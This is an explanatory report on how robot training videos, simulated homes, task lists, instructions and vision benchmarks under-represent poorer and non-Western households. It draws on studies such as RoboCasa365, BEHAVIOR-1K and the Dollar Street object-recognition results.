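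American video may cost less than the difference in wages suggests, because recording is only part of the cost. Someone also has to check the video, label the actions and work out where the hands were. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) quotes an unnamed industry expert who estimates that recording costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparation 500 to 700 yuan. On those figures, tripling the cost of recording would raise the total by only a quarter to a third.

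This is one person's estimate, and it can't apply to all video. Yi reports that data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour in China, which wouldn't cover so much preparation. Much of it presumably gets only light processing, so wages matter a great deal to its cost. The cheapest bulk video may therefore come mainly from low-wage countries, while carefully labelled video could include a larger share of American homes, so two developers who bought the same number of hours could get very different sets of homes.

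Indian homes are in the data largely because recording there is cheap, and the demand for Indian video has little to do with Indian families buying robots. Experts interviewed by NPR said robots cost too much and use too much power to be common in India soon. Objectways' Indian clients want robots for jobs such as tapping rubber trees and dusting solar panels in remote areas. Indian homes could disappear from new datasets if companies found a cheaper source. The founder of another data company told Yang that the boom may not last, because software might become able to convert ordinary YouTube videos into first-person ones.

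In China, the homes in the recordings are more like those of likely customers. Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West, reported in June 2026 that American companies send this work to poorer countries because of labour costs, while Chinese companies can record in their own country. JD.com is working with the government of Suqian, where residents of a "data collection neighbourhood" earn money by filming their chores. These recordings should suit a robot intended for Chinese homes, although homes in a single neighbourhood may not vary much.

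### A recording made in India may not show an Indian home

Some people who record for these companies film in staged or rented homes rather than their own. In the southern Indian city of Karur, Objectways has fitted out one floor of a building as a three-bedroom house, which NPR compares to an Ikea showroom, and a woman chops onions in its fake kitchen. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) reports that the staffing company Instawork also has people recording in private Airbnbs, though its Bengaluru project mainly records market traders at work.

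Both arrangements make sense for the companies, which avoid filming someone's family and can reuse the same rooms, as in China's mock apartments. A set furnished in an international style may also be more useful to American clients than a typical kitchen in Karur. But labeling this video "India" in a dataset is misleading, because the only Indian things in it may be the person's hands and perhaps some of the ingredients.

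### Who gets to record?

Even when people film at home, they aren't typical of their country. The recorders whom MIT Technology Review interviewed include a medical student and a former banker in Nigeria, a tutor in Delhi and an engineering student elsewhere in India. The medical student heard about the job on LinkedIn and YouTube. Four people are too few to represent all recorders, but it isn't surprising that these four are well educated. Micro1 uses an AI system to interview applicants and review their sample videos, so they need a good phone, an internet connection and some confidence with technology.

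The pay also attracts people who have other options. A textile worker in Karur told NPR that she earns $90 a month working six days a week. At the rate paid in Chennai, she could earn the same amount by filming chores for 30 to 45 hours. Jobs that pay this well by local standards are likely to go first to people who hear about them early and already own the equipment.

Some companies provide equipment to people who don't have it, sometimes for a fee. Mifeng, a Chinese data company, rents out cameras for 19 to 39 yuan a day and pays a basic rate of 20 yuan per usable hour of video, according to Yi. A person may therefore have to record one or two usable hours a day just to cover the rental. That is easier for someone with a large, well-lit kitchen than for someone who shares a single room.

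These recorders needn't be rich. The Nigerian student lives in a small studio flat, where he struggles to film anything except ironing. The tutor in Delhi needs an hour to make a 15-minute video because he keeps running out of chores. So poorer homes can appear in the data but add little variety because they have fewer rooms and fewer things to tidy. Someone with a garden, a dishwasher and a dog can record many more kinds of tasks, and Micro1's assignments include gardening and pet care.

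Other people pay for services that record their homes. Rest of World reports that a man in Beijing paid 149 yuan for a three-hour visit from a robot and a human housekeeper. The housekeeper did most of the work, and the robot was there mainly to collect data. These visits produce robot recordings as well as video, but only from households that can afford domestic help.

Reviewing the footage narrows the selection further. Micro1 tells people to keep their hands in view and move at a natural speed, and rejects videos that don't follow these rules. Objectways finds only about half the footage it receives usable. If videos from dark or cramped rooms fail more often, the accepted footage will show better-off homes, on average, than the submitted footage.

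Privacy rules have a similar effect. Reka asks people to record only with the agreement of other adults present, and to keep anyone who doesn't agree out of the picture. Micro1 doesn't allow faces. These rules are sensible but much easier to follow in a home with spare rooms. The tutor in Delhi has to keep his two-year-old daughter away from the camera, and the former banker in Nigeria tries not to film her neighbours when she hangs up washing in their shared yard. Crowded homes are likely to be missing from the data or to look emptier than they are, so a robot's training videos might include many kitchens but very few with three generations of a family in them.

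### Doing chores for the camera

A recording made in someone's own home may still not show how they live. Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties in Shandong province, China, films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour. She told Rest of World that her flat is now spotless because she cleans it so often. Videos like hers show a robot how to wipe a surface, but the surface is usually clean already. The engineering student in India folds the same clothes again and again. Neither would do this without pay, and the videos give a model no indication that the work was unnecessary.

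Companies also remove some habits on purpose. Micro1 says it rejects videos of unsafe methods. Aaron Prather, a roboticist at the standards organisation ASTM International, told MIT Technology Review that people don't always do things safely at home and that robots could learn these bad habits. However, reviewers may find it harder to judge methods they haven't seen before, and could reject a safe way of cooking because it looks dangerous to them.

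Short clips also leave out the order in which people do things at home. Videos in *EgoLive* usually last one to three minutes and show a single activity, and those in RekaDaily-10k average just over a minute. A clip of someone washing a pan doesn't show whether they always wash up before eating, leave it until the morning, or wait for someone else to do it.

Researchers can capture these routines if they exert less control over what people do. For *HD-EPIC* (2025), nine people wore camera glasses every time they entered their kitchens for at least three days in a row. They chose their own recipes and often prepared several dishes at once, switching between them. Their cooking wasn't entirely natural, because they also had to weigh their ingredients and log the nutritional content of their meals. But the video shows how people fit tasks together, which a list of separate chores can't do.

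This kind of recording is much harder to sell. *HD-EPIC* produced 41.3 hours of video, about as much as one Micro1 recorder supplies in a month. Much of an ordinary day in a kitchen is spent waiting, walking about and looking for things, so a company that pays by the hour has good reason to ask for continuous handwork instead. That may be better for teaching a robot to grip a pan, but it is a poor way to find out which pan a family keeps for fish or where they want it put afterwards.

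## What do simulated homes, task lists and instructions take for granted?

Some of the data that robots learn from draws little on real households. Designers decide what a simulated kitchen contains, and they usually include running water and fitted appliances. Researchers decide which chores robots should practise, and a well-known list of 1,000 chores reflects what people in the United States want from a robot. Someone also writes an instruction to accompany each recording, and most of these are short English commands.

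### Scans of large, furnished buildings

Researchers can copy a real home into a simulator by scanning it. Someone moves a tripod with colour and depth cameras around the building, and software joins the images into a 3D model. Simulated robots use these models mainly to practise finding their way around, because nothing in a plain scan opens or moves.

*Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) is a dataset of scans of 90 buildings, mostly private homes but also offices and churches. The average building has 2.6 floors and 517 square metres of floor space, more than twice as much as a typical new American house. The paper's description of the dataset doesn't name any countries.

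*Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* (Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2021) followed with 1,000 scans of buildings in 38 countries, including homes, offices, shops and restaurants. The scans cover 181 states, provinces and similar regions, 43 of them American states. These figures don't show how many buildings were scanned in each country. Matterport, which makes the cameras, claimed to have scanned sites in more than 150 countries, according to Robotics 24/7's *Matterport and Facebook Release Open-Source Spatial Dataset to Train Robots and AI*. Facebook AI said in *Introducing the Habitat-Matterport 3D research data set for training embodied AI* (2021) that it hoped to add scans from many more countries.

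The selection process probably favoured better-off homes. Fifteen volunteers scored each candidate from 1 to 5, partly on whether it had realistic, dense furnishing and objects that a person might use. Three experts then chose among the high scorers, keeping a mix of buildings with different numbers of floors. A sparsely furnished home would probably have scored badly, although furniture does make a scan more useful, since a robot learns little from crossing an empty room. The smallest building in HM3D has 49 square metres of floor, several times the area of many one-room homes.

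Researchers still use HM3D to represent ordinary homes. *Prior-SG* (2026), which presents a system for dividing a robot's map into regions, uses it for "standard" indoor spaces and adds a university campus and a train station for variety.

The older *Embodied Question Answering* (2017) used a much narrower definition of a home. Its researchers took houses that people had designed with online interior-design software and kept only those that had a kitchen, living room, dining room and bedroom, and 300 to 800 square metres of interior space. Those rules would exclude most of the world's homes, including most American ones.

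### Kitchens from magazines and property listings

A simulated robot can practise chores only if doors open and it can pick objects up, so researchers build homes from separate 3D models. AI2-THOR, a widely used simulator, has kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 120 rooms and 118 kinds of object in one test that uses AI2-THOR. ProcTHOR generates whole houses automatically. The 3D-FRONT collection contains 18,797 furnished rooms with layouts by professional designers, according to *Automatic Scene Generation* (2024).

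Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues (2024) wanted the simulated kitchens in *RoboCasa* to reflect homes around the world, and looked for examples in home-design and architecture magazines. They modelled ten floor plans, from a single wall of units to a U shape with an island, and 12 styles, including Scandinavian, Coastal and Mediterranean. A style changes the surfaces, cabinet doors and choice of appliances. The Mediterranean kitchens have colourful textures and glass-fronted cabinets, but a robot would wash up in much the same way in the Scandinavian ones.

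The successor, *RoboCasa365*, uses floor plans copied from 50 homes for sale on Zillow, an American property website. The homes were in the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin, Denver, Boston and Atlanta. Each floor plan was combined with 50 styles to make 2,500 kitchens.

These kitchens use 12 types of fixture and appliance: blenders, coffee machines, dishwashers, electric kettles, fridges, microwaves, ovens, sinks, stand mixers, stoves, toasters and toaster ovens. About 40 of the 65 single-skill tasks need a fridge, dishwasher, oven, microwave or smaller electrical appliance. The 57 kinds of object added since the first version include hot dog buns, marshmallows and a pizza cutter, but also turmeric and kebab skewers.

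The list of fixtures has 49 models of sink but no charcoal or wood stove, water tank or rice cooker. A robot could practise at all of these sinks without ever scooping water from a bucket. The published lists of layouts and tasks do not include cooking at floor level, cooking outdoors or sharing a kitchen with other families.

Language models supplied many of the chores. Nasiriany and colleagues asked GPT-4 for common kitchen activities and compiled a list of 20, which includes making toast, defrosting food and baking but not cooking rice. They argue that language models capture what people do because the models learn from what people write online, but people write about some kitchens far more than others, and a model can repeat that imbalance. The 60 activities for *RoboCasa365* also came from language models, and the tasks based on them include reheating a waffle, adding ice to lemonade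 and portioning hot dogs.

### Who chose the 1,000 chores in BEHAVIOR-1K?

Li and colleagues ran a survey so that their benchmark, or standard test, would reflect what people need from robots. They first collected 540 activities from three sets of time-use surveys, one American, one European and one multinational. They then looked for more in the titles of over 180,000 articles on WikiHow, a website of practical instructions.

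Before asking anyone's opinion, the researchers removed activities that their simulator or task language couldn't handle, including those that take more than a day, involve other people or live animals, or need a sense other than sight. They give drying seeds overnight and sweetening food as examples. The same rules would exclude feeding a child, keeping chickens, and much of the pickling, fermenting and sun-drying that some households do. This left 2,090 activities.

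The survey targeted the general population of the United States and had 1,461 participants. It ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each questionnaire listed 50 activities, and respondents rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do each one. The researchers collected 50 ratings per activity and repeated four questions to catch careless answers.

About 75% of the respondents were white, a larger share than in the American population, and 43% were women. Most had incomes between $30,000 and $150,000, particularly in the lower half of that range. Fewer than 6% reported a disability. Li and colleagues suggest that future surveys could focus on disabled and elderly people, who may benefit most from robots.

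Average ratings ran from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor were rated highest, and playing games was near the bottom. The final 1,000 activities are the 909 with the highest ratings and 91 that researchers had chosen themselves for an earlier benchmark.

Almost half of the 2,090 candidates made the final list, so the survey may have mattered less than the earlier steps. A chore that was missing from both the time-use surveys and WikiHow, or was too hard to simulate, could not make the list however much people wanted help with it.

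The researchers next had to define when each activity was finished. Workers collected five WikiHow articles per activity, and the researchers extracted the objects they mentioned. Other workers used those objects to write the starting conditions and the goal, such as food being cooked and on a plate. Reviewers rated how reasonable these definitions were, giving them almost 5 out of 5 on average. However, each activity has only one definition, so a household that wants the same chore done differently would need another.

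The activities take place in 50 scenes, of which 23 are houses, some with gardens. Judging by their names and rooms, many of the 23 are separate floors of the same building or repeat an earlier house with a garden added, so they seem to show about nine different houses. Their rooms include home offices, playrooms, a pantry, an exercise room and two saunas, but the list doesn't include a shared or outdoor kitchen.

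The ratings come only from Americans, though European and multinational surveys widened the range of chores, and many chores on the list, such as washing floors, matter almost everywhere. A family that washes clothes by hand or carries water home might want help with those jobs first, but few of the American respondents would have had reason to consider them. A high score would therefore be good evidence that a robot can do chores many Americans want done, but weaker evidence that it would be useful to families elsewhere.

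### Could simulation include the missing homes?

The main argument for simulation is that it makes variety easy to produce. Nasiriany and colleagues point out that software can generate new surfaces and objects as well as recordings. Most of their 2,509 objects came from a program that turns text into 3D models.

There is evidence that this variety helps. *RoboCasa365* trained a model on simulated recordings from 5, 25 or 2,500 kitchens and tested it in ten others. Average success rose from 29.6% with 5 kitchens to 39.6% with 25 and 44.7% with 2,500. The first increase came entirely from new styles, because the 5-kitchen and 25-kitchen sets used the same five floor plans. When a few demonstrations from the test kitchens were added, success still rose from 53.3% with the smallest set to 62.4% with the largest. But all the test kitchens came from the original magazine-based designs, so the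 experiment can't show whether the robot would cope with a charcoal stove on the floor.

Simulators already have some of the features needed to include such kitchens. OmniGibson, the simulator Li and colleagues built for BEHAVIOR-1K, can model liquids, heat and fire. Its catalogue includes buckets that can hold liquid and embers that generate a temperature of 1,093°C. Simulating liquids takes a lot of computing power, but these features could be used to build a kitchen with stored water and a charcoal stove.

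In *Spatial Foundry*, Lin and Song (November 2026) used GPT-6 to generate floor plans for simulated homes from rules drawn from American residential guidance, including the International Residential Code. People checked that the rooms connected and the stairs were usable, and software added furniture, producing 5,280 furnished versions of US-style homes. The templates include kitchen islands, linen cupboards and bathrooms attached to main bedrooms.

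Lin and Song made these homes mainly for training models to understand and generate 3D spaces, but the method could also work for robots. It takes its rules as an input, so another team could replace them with figures from a national census or household survey. Many countries already collect data on the number of rooms in a home, its water source and its cooking fuel. With these figures, a team could generate each kind of home in proportion to how common it is, instead of adding a single token kitchen with a bucket.

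RoboCasa, RoboCasa365 and Spatial Foundry use design magazines, American property listings and American building guidance rather than housing data from poorer countries. Changing that would take more work than generating rooms. For RoboCasa365, people steered a simulated robot through each basic task 100 times before software turned those demonstrations into 10,000. Washing up with two basins would need its own human demonstrations, preferably from someone who does it every day.

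### Thousands of recordings and 49 words

Robot datasets also contain written instructions, which are often much less varied than the recordings. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) examined five datasets used to train or test vision-language-action models (VLAs). They counted different commands and words, measured how far the text shrank when compressed, compared the commands' meaning and grammar, and looked for features such as negation. For comparison, they used ALFRED and SCOUT, two robotics datasets designed with more attention to language.

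| Dataset | Content | Different commands | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Robots in Google's office kitchens | 577 | 49 |
| TacoPlay | A robot arm handling objects in unstructured "play" | 403 | 74 |
| LIBERO | Simulated robot tasks | 112 | 79 |
| Language Table | A robot arm pushing blocks | 127,370 | 928 |
| BRIDGE | The early version of BridgeData | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| ALFRED (comparison) | Simulated household tasks | 126,005 | 2,627 |
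| SCOUT (comparison) | People directing a robot as it moves around | 8,795 | 1,631 |

Wanna and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the instructions in each of the five VLA datasets are unique. This probably overstates the repetition, because they seem to have counted the same instruction many times within each recorded trajectory. Their totals of 3.7 million instructions for RT-1 and 7 million for Language Table are about 50 and 16 times the number of trajectories in those datasets. The number of distinct instructions is less than 1% of the number of trajectories in RT-1, but almost 30% in Language Table.

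RT-1's 49 words include Coke, Pepsi, 7up and Red Bull, but no word for washing, wiping or cooking.

The audit measured repetition rather than language coverage, but its examples are in English. Wanna and colleagues describe BRIDGE as mainly English and welcome its use of words common in Indian English, such as "brinjal" (aubergine) and "kadai" (a deep cooking pan). Many of BRIDGE's kitchens were toys, so these words may reflect who wrote the instructions more than whose kitchens the robot worked in.

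Many instructions have several steps, but at most 1% or 2% contain a negation such as "not", and conditions such as "if" are similarly rare. People often need these words to explain household rules, like not putting a certain pan in the dishwasher.

In some datasets, a robot can succeed while mostly ignoring the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) trained a program to guess the instruction from a single camera image, and for the LIBERO dataset the image was enough. Such data could encourage the tendency Ai and colleagues reported to ignore the instruction in a familiar setting.

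Wanna and colleagues didn't test whether repetitive instructions make robots perform worse, and one experiment suggests that simple rewording may not matter much. *RoboCasa365* tested GR00T N1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's robot model, on instructions reworded by a language model. Success fell from 40.6% to 38.3% on one group of multi-step tasks and from 42.1% to 39.2% on another. Moving the cameras reduced success more, to 28.8% and 31.5%. The reworded instructions meant much the same as the originals, so this result doesn't show how the robot would handle a new restriction or another language.

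Developers can add variety to the instructions without recording more chores. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) describes rewriting instructions with a vision-language model, so that "pick up the blue coffee mug" might become "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining* (2025) found that instructions based on video of everyday human activities used a wider range of words than those in existing robot datasets. Rewording alone doesn't change the task, so it can't teach a robot a household rule that the recordings don't show.

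## How much worse do vision models do in poorer homes, and why?

Vision models recognise fewer household objects in photographs of poorer homes than of richer ones. Published gaps range from about 10 percentage points to almost 40, depending on the models and on how strictly researchers score the answers. Better models haven't closed the gap. Many everyday objects in poorer homes look unlike the web pictures that models learn from, but some of the measured gap comes from the labels in the tests.

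All of these tests used photographs, and none involved a robot.

### Where the photographs on the web come from

For years, researchers trained many vision models on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, or Open Images, which has about nine million. Neither lists the country where each photograph was taken. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) worked out the country for as many photographs as they could from clues such as web addresses and accompanying text.

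About 45% of the ImageNet photographs that researchers could trace to a country came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, 32% came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. The researchers could trace only about two million of the Open Images photographs, and the rest may have a somewhat different mix of countries.

They then checked whether this skew affected what models recognised. People in Hyderabad, India, searched the web for pictures from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet tended to mistake Indian bridegrooms for chain mail, a kind of armour. Another, trained on Open Images, was less confident about bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan than about those from the United States and Australia. These tests may understate the problem, because the search tools that supplied the photographs rely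 partly on image recognition and may have missed photographs they couldn't interpret.

Newer collections have a skew similar to ImageNet's, including much larger ones such as LAION-5B. Several studies cited in *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that these collections contain far more data from North America and Europe than from Africa, South Asia and parts of Latin America.

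### Soap mistaken for food

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested household objects rather than photographs of bridegrooms, which are weak evidence about kitchens. It used Dollar Street photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. Dollar Street's income figure is an estimate of what each adult in the home consumes in a month. It is adjusted for local prices and includes the value of any food the family grows.

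The researchers, who worked at Facebook, tested six systems. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, as they stood in February 2019, and the sixth was a research model trained on public data. Each system made five guesses for each of about 20,000 photographs, which showed 117 kinds of object or scene. People living in the United States then judged whether any of the five matched the photograph's label, a measure called top-5 accuracy. The researchers think that using only US judges made very little difference.

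All six systems were less accurate in poorer homes, by about 10 percentage points between households living on less than $50 a month and those living on more than $3,500. Average accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 90% across countries. It was about 15 points higher on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso, although the conference version of the paper by DeVries and colleagues gives this figure for Amazon's system alone. Facebook's system showed a similar pattern across countries.

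One photograph shows soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food, with answers including cheese, bread and turmeric. For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, two systems answered soap dispenser, and most of the others answered sink, tap or bathroom accessory. Those answers weren't all correct, but they were things found in the same part of the house as soap.

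Poorer homes are more common in some countries than in others, so a gap between countries could be mistaken for an effect of income. DeVries and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so differences between countries can't be the whole explanation.

### A 39-point gap in a stricter test

*The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger version of the collection, prepared for training and testing models. This version has 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries. The Swedish foundation Gapminder had sent photographers to each home for up to a day to photograph as many as 289 kinds of household item or activity. Gapminder didn't pay the families, and it made a particular effort to reach poor and isolated places.

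The researchers matched 96 of the labels to ImageNet categories and tested seven types of model trained on ImageNet. They counted an answer as right only if the matching category was among the model's five best guesses.

| Monthly income | Average top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| $27–200 | 18.0% |
| $200–684 | 34.1% |
| $685–1,997 | 44.7% |
| $1,998–19,671 | 57.4% |

The gap between the poorest and richest quarters was 39 points, about four times the gap that DeVries and colleagues found, even though they compared more extreme incomes. Scoring probably explains much of the difference, because a human judge can accept a reasonable synonym, whereas this test accepted only one category. The commercial systems may also have learned from more varied data than ImageNet. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring method and the models tested.

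Gaviria Rojas and colleagues then fine-tuned one of the models, a ResNet, by training it further on 60% of the photographs. They tested it on homes that weren't in the training photographs. Its accuracy averaged 75.0% and was similar at every income level. The best of the original models had barely passed 20% in the poorest group, IEEE Spectrum reports, while the fine-tuned one reached at least 70% in all four income groups.

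This result rules out the explanation that the gap exists because photographs of poor homes are too dark or blurred to make out. If they were, extra training could not have raised accuracy there to the level of rich homes. A model can recognise the objects once it has seen similar ones.

But the fine-tuned model also learned how Dollar Street uses its labels, which helps to explain why accuracy rose in the richest homes too. It was tested only on the 96 categories of object it had been fine-tuned on, in pictures from the same project, so the experiment can't show how well it would recognise other household objects.

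### Did better models close the gap?

Computer vision improved enormously in the decade after ImageNet appeared, and it would be natural to expect poorer homes to benefit along with everyone else's. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, checked this with 98 models, from early ResNets to versions of CLIP trained on two billion images. They counted only each model's first guess and defined the gap as the largest difference between any two regions:

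$$\Delta = \max_{i,j} |P_i - P_j|$$

On Dollar Street photographs, the models' accuracy differed most between Europe and Africa. The gap grew from 5.4 points for the models with the lowest ImageNet scores to 19.1 points for those with the highest.

Newer models recognised objects better in both African and European homes, but accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe. The tripling of the gap is less alarming than it sounds, because the weakest models did badly everywhere and so the gap started small. Still, a rising ImageNet score was a poor guide to how much a model had improved for African households.

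On GeoDE, another set of photographs from around the world, accuracy rose at similar rates in each region, so the gap did not clearly widen. ResNets had an average gap of 5.0 points on GeoDE and 14.5 on Dollar Street, and the best CLIP model had gaps of 6.5 and 17.0. Dollar Street's gaps may be larger because it includes many very poor and remote homes.

More data and larger models did not narrow the regional gap either, but retraining did. Richards and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns the encoder's output into a label, on Dollar Street photographs. Average accuracy on other Dollar Street photographs rose from 23% to 77%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. The gap also fell on GeoDE, from 4.9 to 1.6 points, even though GeoDE supplied none of the training photographs, so the model had learned more than Dollar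 Street's labelling habits. Because the rest of the model stayed the same, its encoder must already have captured much of the information needed to tell these objects apart.

All of those models date from 2023 or earlier. The most recent model with published Dollar Street results by income appears to be Meta's vision encoder DINOv3. *DINOv3* (2025) groups homes using a formula from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which puts the low-income band below about $90 a month and the high-income band above about $1,800. It reports performance 23% lower in the low band than in the high band, and about equal in the middle and high bands. This suggests the remaining gap mainly affects the poorest homes.

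The gap between Europe and Africa narrowed modestly, from just over 17% for DINOv2 to just over 14% for its successor, DINOv3. These are relative differences, so they don't compare directly with gaps in percentage points. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 64%, for example, is a relative drop of 20% but a gap of 16 points.

The two DINO papers also give different figures for the older model. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a 25.7% drop from Europe to Africa and a 31.7% difference between rich and poor homes. Comparing those figures with DINOv3's would suggest a much larger improvement than the newer paper reports. The comparison within the DINOv3 paper is safer, because the same team presumably tested both models in the same way.

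DINOv3 came out in August 2025, and nobody seems to have published similar results for the leading models of 2026. They may well do better, but the record of earlier models is a reason not to infer that from scores on other tests.

### A gap inside the United States

*Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models identify rooms instead of objects. The study used nearly a million photographs without people in them: about 1,200 from Dollar Street, over 100,000 from Airbnb listings around the world, and almost 800,000 from Airbnb listings in the United States.

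One of the models was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers grouped countries by the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. GPT-4V's accuracy depended heavily on which photographs they used:

| Photographs | Low development | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 43% | 56% | 79% | 91% |
| International Airbnb listings | 79% | 80% | 81% | 82% |

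On Dollar Street, a country's level of development was no longer a statistically significant predictor once the researchers accounted for family income. The Airbnb differences were too small to be significant. Hosts photograph their homes to attract paying guests, and a flat in a poor country that appeals to foreign visitors may look much like one in a rich country. Both results suggest that the model's performance depends more on what is in a home than on which country the home is in.

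Some of the Dollar Street gap may come from caution. GPT-4V gave vague answers such as "room" or "dwelling" for 37% of photographs from the least developed countries and 5% from the most developed. Greene and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less sure of those rooms, or that OpenAI had taught it to avoid insulting labels. Older models' five best guesses included an insulting term like "slum", "jail cell" or "ruin" for 27% of the Dollar Street photographs.

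The researchers labelled about 1,000 photographs from the American listings by hand. GPT-4V was right about 80% of the time in lower-income counties and 91% in higher-income ones. A shortage of American photographs can't easily explain this gap, since the United States supplies so many of the web's pictures. Training pictures may also leave out poorer homes within the countries they cover best.

This is weaker evidence than the Dollar Street results. The income figures describe whole counties, and an Airbnb host may be much richer than their neighbours. The confidence interval printed for the GPT-4V result doesn't contain the estimate, so it is clearly a misprint, and readers can't tell how precise the result is. But the older models were also less accurate in poorer counties, which makes it less likely that the GPT-4V result is due to chance.

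### What makes these objects harder to recognise?

DeVries and colleagues could only suggest causes by looking at examples. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) looked for them systematically in about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs.

For each kind of object, the researchers chose three typical photographs, normally the ones that a standard model recognised most confidently. Ten annotators in South-East Asia then compared every other photograph of that kind of object with these three and marked how it differed. They had 16 factors to choose from, including colour, shape, texture, background and lighting, and marked about three per photograph.

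The researchers then measured which factors were unusually common among a model's mistakes, using an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{mistake}) - P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among mistakes as among all the photographs, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common among mistakes. CLIP, the model studied most closely, had a top-5 accuracy 25.7 points lower in low-income homes than in high-income ones.

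**Objects that look different.** Texture had the highest error ratio in low-income homes, at 1.7. Annotators marked it in 10.2% of photographs from those homes and 2.0% from high-income ones. Roofs, ceilings, nappies, radios and floors differed most between rich and poor homes, while pens and phones hardly differed. The quarter of object types that varied most with income lost about three times as much accuracy as the quarter that varied least.

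But texture can't explain most of the gap. If CLIP went from getting every one of those low-income photographs wrong to getting them all right, its accuracy in low-income homes would rise by about 10 points, well short of the 25.7-point gap.

Attempts to fix the texture problem also had mixed results. Gustafson and colleagues found that a ResNet trained to depend less on texture was 4.1 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet on the low-income photographs that annotators had marked for texture. When Richards and colleagues tested the same approach on all of Dollar Street, it slightly widened the gap between Europe and Africa, from 15.2 to 16.2 points.

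A model can use an object's surroundings as a clue to what it is, but unfamiliar surroundings can mislead it. A bathroom sink can help a model identify the toothbrush beside it, but DeVries and colleagues noticed that some homes in Dollar Street have no bathroom, so the toothbrush is somewhere else. In photographs from Africa, Gustafson and colleagues found that background was the factor most closely associated with CLIP's mistakes on bathrooms and showers, with error ratios of 1.1 and 1.2. Photographs of a home where a family cooks, washes and sleeps in one room would contain many such misleading clues.

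In low-income homes, CLIP's mistakes were also associated with darker lighting and with occlusion, where something blocks part of the object. Annotators marked most factors about equally often at every income level, with texture the main exception, so the association probably isn't explained by poorer homes being darker and more crowded. CLIP may cope with a half-hidden sofa if it is a familiar type but not if it already looks unusual. In high-income homes, CLIP's mistakes were most associated with objects that looked small in the picture.

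Changing the model's design made little difference. Gustafson and colleagues compared several types of model, with different training methods and up to a billion training images, and most had similar gaps and weaknesses.

These are associations, and several factors can occur in the same photograph. A stronger test would be to photograph the same object while changing one thing at a time, such as the floor or the light.

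### When a clay pot counts as a refrigerator

Gapminder labelled its photographs by what people used the objects for. DeVries and colleagues noticed that "refrigerator" in a poorer home could mean a pot used to keep food cool. In a home where people clean their teeth with their fingers, a photograph of a hand can be labelled "toothbrush". A model that identified a hand in that photograph would be correct but scored as wrong.

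Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disagreed with the labels on 18.1% of the photographs. The researchers showed these photographs to more people, on several continents, who rejected the label almost half the time, or for roughly 9% of all the photographs in the study. Disagreement was highest for toilet paper, refrigerators and toothbrushes, for which poorer households may use substitutes. If most of the disputed photographs come from poor homes, the labels could account for a sizeable part of the gap.

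Unfamiliarity with local customs doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. People from the region where a photograph was taken rejected 49.1% of the disputed labels, and people from elsewhere rejected 46.8%.

Nwatu and colleagues tried to improve these labels in their *Culture Affordance Atlas*, which groups objects by what people use them for. The sleeping group, for example, can include a Western bed, a Nepalese charpai (a bed with a woven surface) and a Malawian straw mat.

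The researchers first had GPT-4o describe the function of each of 270 Dollar Street labels, so that "bed" became an "object that provides a place to sleep". A second model wrote a caption for each photograph, and GPT-4 picked out the object in the caption that served that function. The researchers corrected 1,458 of the resulting names by hand. They also asked 21 people in seven countries whether the descriptions fitted a sample of photographs, and they said yes 90% of the time.

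The first edition has 367 pairs of objects and functions, covering 288 objects and 46 functions. Each pair has at least one published source, usually an ethnographic study, confirming that people use the object that way. Some objects appear in several pairs. A home in Togo uses charcoal as cooking fuel, while one in Malawi uses it to clean teeth, and people use bowls to serve and prepare food and to wash their hands or clothes.

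On average, 38.25% of the photographs under a label showed an object that didn't match it. This is best read as a rough estimate of how often one English word covers things that look quite different, not as the share of Dollar Street's labels that are wrong. A straw mat labelled "bed" counts as a mismatch even if someone sleeps on it every night. The estimate is rough partly because GPT-4o did the matching, using names that came mostly from other models, so a mistake in a caption could count as a mismatch.

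Nwatu and colleagues then took the 100 objects that appeared least often in their new labels, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for them in the official label lists of seven widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Labels in the list | Rare objects found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Images | 19,868 | 61 |
| LVIS | 1,230 | 28 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8 |
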